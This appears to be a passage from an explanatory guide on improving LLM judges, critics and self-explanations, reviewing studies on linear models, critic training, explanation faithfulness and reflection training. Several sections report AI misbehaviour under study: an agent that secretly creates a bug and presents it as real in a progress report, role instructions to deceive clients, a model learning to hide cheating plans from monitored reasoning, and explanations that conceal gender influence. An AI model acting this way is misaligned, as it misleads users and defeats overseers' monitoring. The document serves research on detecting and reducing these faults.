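| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Artificial task with ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better on every task. The faculty ratings come from Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions, and the .19 there is shaky because it rests on only 23 students. The general pattern arises because different weighted sums give similar results when every cue is weighted in the right direction. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80 even if X and Y are unrelated. The judges mainly contributed knowledge of which cues to look at and in which direction they pointed.

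Replacing judges with equations doesn't always improve accuracy. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists the change for each study. Accuracy rose by .17 for psychology students forecasting grades, for example, but fell by .14 and .17 for clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests. Equations were more accurate overall, and there was no clear evidence that the benefit depended on whether the judges were experts.

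### Decision aids

A decision aid still relies on the judge for part of the work. In a study Dawes describes, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the feature ratings did. The doctors had noticed the features that mattered but combined them badly. An equation fitted to their overall ratings would have reproduced that mistake, so the weights had to be fitted to survival times.

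When no outcomes exist, people can agree on the weights in advance. In the 1970s, when Denver was arguing over a new police bullet, the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers to name what a bullet should achieve and ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those criteria. They weighted the criteria equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on any other weighting. The city adopted the resulting choice, which stopped an attacker more effectively than the bullet in use and was less likely to injure.

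A developer can treat a language model the same way by asking about each fault separately and combining the answers with a formula. For the invented judge of 400 summaries, the formula would give length and the source label a weight of zero. Anyone could then see how the faults add up to a score. But each answer is also a verdict, and the label may still influence it. The formula would also discard the 33.5% of variance that was systematic but unexplained, some of which may have reflected real knowledge.

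### Training critics

In 2024, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* described a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings to critique code, including code with bugs that people had planted. Making the critic more thorough helped it catch more real bugs, but it also invented more. People working with the critic invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone. The trade-off resembles the one between hits and false alarms, so a critic has improved only if it finds more real bugs for the same number of invented ones.

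Later developers also rewarded critics for the effects of their critiques, such as how much a text improved when another model revised it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable reviser may improve a text while ignoring the critique, and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice.

They demonstrated the second problem with 1,000 writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts twice, once with critiques from an 8-billion-parameter model and once with critiques from a 32-billion-parameter one. On a 10-point scale, a judge model rated the larger critic's critiques 0.13 points higher, but Qwen3-8B scored 0.22 points lower on following them. The texts still improved by 0.09 points more with the larger critic's critiques. These differences are small, and three of the five revisers tested followed the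 larger critic's advice as well as the smaller critic's or slightly better.

In one example of what can go wrong, the smaller critic suggested local changes to a martial-arts story, such as adding a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. Its critique scored higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser's adherence score was much lower (3.50 against 8.75).

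Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with a reward based jointly on the critique and the revision. A judge model checks whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it and whether that aspect of the text improves. The table shows how many points Qwen3-8B's drafts gained on a 100-point scale with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Improvement |
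|---|---|
| None, just a request to revise | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120B, with no special training | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for how good the revision is | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for both and for being followed | 2.78 |

About a third of the best gain would have come from a second attempt without any critique. The rest depended on the critique matching the text, which is good evidence that the critic's feedback was specific. When Kim and colleagues also trained the reviser on its improved drafts, alternating this with further training of the critic, the scores of the reviser's first drafts rose from 72.33 to 76.72. Critics trained for other revisers helped less, adding 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 for the matched critic.

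It is less clear whether the critiques became more accurate. The texts had no known flaws to check the critiques against, so a language model decided which weaknesses were real. A second judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, but two models can make the same mistakes. The training also covered only creative writing and research reports.

Rewarding a critic for critiques that a small model can follow has another drawback when the reader is a supervisor. The most important flaw in a proof may be that its central idea fails. No small model could repair that, so this training gives the critic little reward for pointing it out.

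### Training explanations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used experiments, rather than a judge's opinion, to determine which explanations were correct. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict this result from the question and the hint.

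The trained copy got both parts right for 83.4% of new questions. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, did so for 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B without training did so for 8.9%. The untrained model said in only 8.6% of cases that the hint mattered, although the hint had changed its answer in about half of them. Its accounts were mostly incomplete in the sense used earlier, and training corrected much of that.

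In a second task, the explainers predicted the effect of replacing an activation from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", with one from a similar sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of". The copy scored 64.0%, Llama 54.1% and the untrained model 5.0%. In a third task, they described the kinds of text that activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. On a 100-point scale of similarity to reference descriptions, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

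Li and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to privileged access, but results on the third task suggest that it comes from having similar activations, even in a different model. The closely related Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's directions as well as the model's own copy did, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. In the hint task, the copy could also have succeeded by working out how it would answer without the hint. Singh and colleagues raised this objection to earlier experiments. The explainer describes the model as it was before fine-tuning.

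For a developer, the explanations did become more accurate, because they matched experiments whose results the explainer hadn't seen. It is uncertain how far this extends, since every hint had the same simple form. In the third task, Li and colleagues did test inputs unlike the training ones by using whole activations instead of single directions. The trained copy did modestly better, scoring 49.7 on a measure of how well the descriptions predict the activations, compared with 43.3 for the best of five attempts by the untrained model. Li and colleagues say that users must check such explanations by stricter methods when the stakes are high.

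Other training results differ in how well they carry over to new cases. After training, Plunkett and colleagues' models reported preferences more accurately, even for characters left out of the training. Laubrock's model learned to recognize AI-written news but did worse than chance on chats.

### Changing the answer to fit the explanation

The opposite approach keeps the explanation and changes the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never gender.

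Their method requires no training and has four steps:

1. A helper model lists the factors in the question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. The main model answers and explains, and the helper marks the factors that the explanation doesn't credit.
3. The helper deletes those factors from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user sees only this second answer and its explanation.

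If the explanation never mentions gender and the helper has removed every trace of it, the second answer can't depend on gender. The user doesn't need to suspect beforehand that gender matters.

Luo and colleagues first tested questions in which a hint had changed the model's answer. They measured how much each factor influenced the answers and how often the explanations credited it. After the repair, the correlation between these two measures rose from .27 to .87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from .34 to .92 for Gemma 4 12B. The explanations also became more useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions. Before the repair, they had made another model's predictions worse.

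With the paper's method in place, every hint that changed an answer also appeared in the explanation. This perfect score means less than it seems to, because the method guarantees it by deleting every hint that the explanation doesn't mention.

The results were weaker on questions that invite social stereotypes, where the relevant factors are harder to separate.

| Model | No repair | Removal | Removal plus splitting the question into parts |
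|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | .78 | .79 | .89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .73 | .80 | .84 |
| Gemma 4 12B | .62 | .82 | .80 |

The uncertainty intervals overlap in every row. Removal reduced the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 in Qwen3.5-27B but didn't reduce it in Qwen3.5-9B. The 9B model's explanations cited different factors each time, so the helper kept deleting different things.

The repaired account is more accurate, but it describes a new decision and doesn't explain why the model gave its first answer. The method also doesn't fix unsound explanations, and it assumes that a factor the model fails to mention shouldn't count. That assumption is reasonable for gender in hiring, but it is dangerous when a medical model uses a patient's drug allergy without citing it. Some factors are also hard to remove. A helper can strip the source label from a summary, for example, but it can't remove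 the summary's length.

### Training on what the model would say if interrupted

For models that could state a fault but don't, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a different remedy, called counterfactual reflection training. Results from the Jacobian lens suggested that models reason silently with representations of words they might say. If so, changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption.

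The researchers started ten thousand tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, interrupted each one at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote its reply with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then deleted the principles and fine-tuned the model to write the same reply without them. The training rewarded only these replies, not the model's behavior in the tasks.

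They tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one by editing the code. The model had to continue as that agent and write a progress report. Its average score fell from .25 to .07, on a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real. In the other test, instructions for a professional role contained a hidden order to deceive, for example to exaggerate legal risks so that clients would pay more. The average deception score fell from .38 to .05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the order.

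After the training, the lens found more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model began its reply. The researchers removed the directions for these words to see whether they mattered. In the first test, the trained model's score went back up to .22 while the untrained model's stayed at .25, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared. In the second, the trained model's score rose to .23 and the untrained model's rose to .48. The gap shrank only from .33 to .25, so most of that improvement must have another source.

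The transcript shows who created the bug, so it confirms that the progress reports became truer. The role-plays were also quite unlike the interrupted tasks used in training, which is encouraging. But the evidence comes from one model, with language models as graders, and both tests concern honesty about things the model could already put into words, so there is no evidence that the method would help with a fault the model can't express. Developers should also check that a model trained this way doesn't start saying it created bugs that it only found.

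### The danger of rewarding what looks harmless

Rewarding explanations for how they look is easier than checking them. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for mentioning in its reasoning that it planned to cheat could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating.

Telling a model to ignore an influence can make that influence harder to see. When Luo and colleagues told their models to ignore any opinion in the question, the explanations improved on the correlation measure, to .48 and .57. But in the cases where a hint still changed the answer, fewer explanations disclosed its influence, so someone reading them would have concluded that the instruction had worked perfectly. The disclosure score fell from .23 to .02 in Qwen3.5-9B and from .12 to zero in Gemma 4 12B.

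Readings of activations are open to the same problem. Reflection training rewarded only text, but it changed both what the lens showed and how the model behaved. If a developer instead rewarded a model directly for activations that read as "honest", training would favor any change that produces that reading. Without any intent on the model's part, training could then leave the behavior as it was and move the telltale information to where the lens can't detect it.

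It is safer to reward explanations that agree with an experiment's results, as Li and colleagues did. Their explainer received the same reward for correctly reporting that a hint had changed the answer as for correctly reporting that it hadn't. Developers should also keep at least one measurement out of training, such as captured weights on new cases or a set of planted faults, and not use it to choose between trained versions. Otherwise they will have nothing to check the explanations against.

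### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The remedies near the top of this table are cheaper and change less, so they are worth ruling out first.

| Diagnosis | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| The grader or the answer key is wrong | Correct the measurement and leave the model alone |
| The reply form has no place for the fault | Add one, and check how often the model uses it on sound items |
| A cue that shouldn't matter drives the verdict | Delete the cue, or ask about each fault separately and combine the answers with a formula |
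| The model doesn't detect the fault | Train it on labeled examples of the fault, since training its critiques first would reward guesses |
| The model can state the fault but leaves it out | Train it on reflections, and test it without asking for any |
| The model detects the fault but can't explain it | Train it on explanations that match experiments or known faults, and test it on faults of a new kind |
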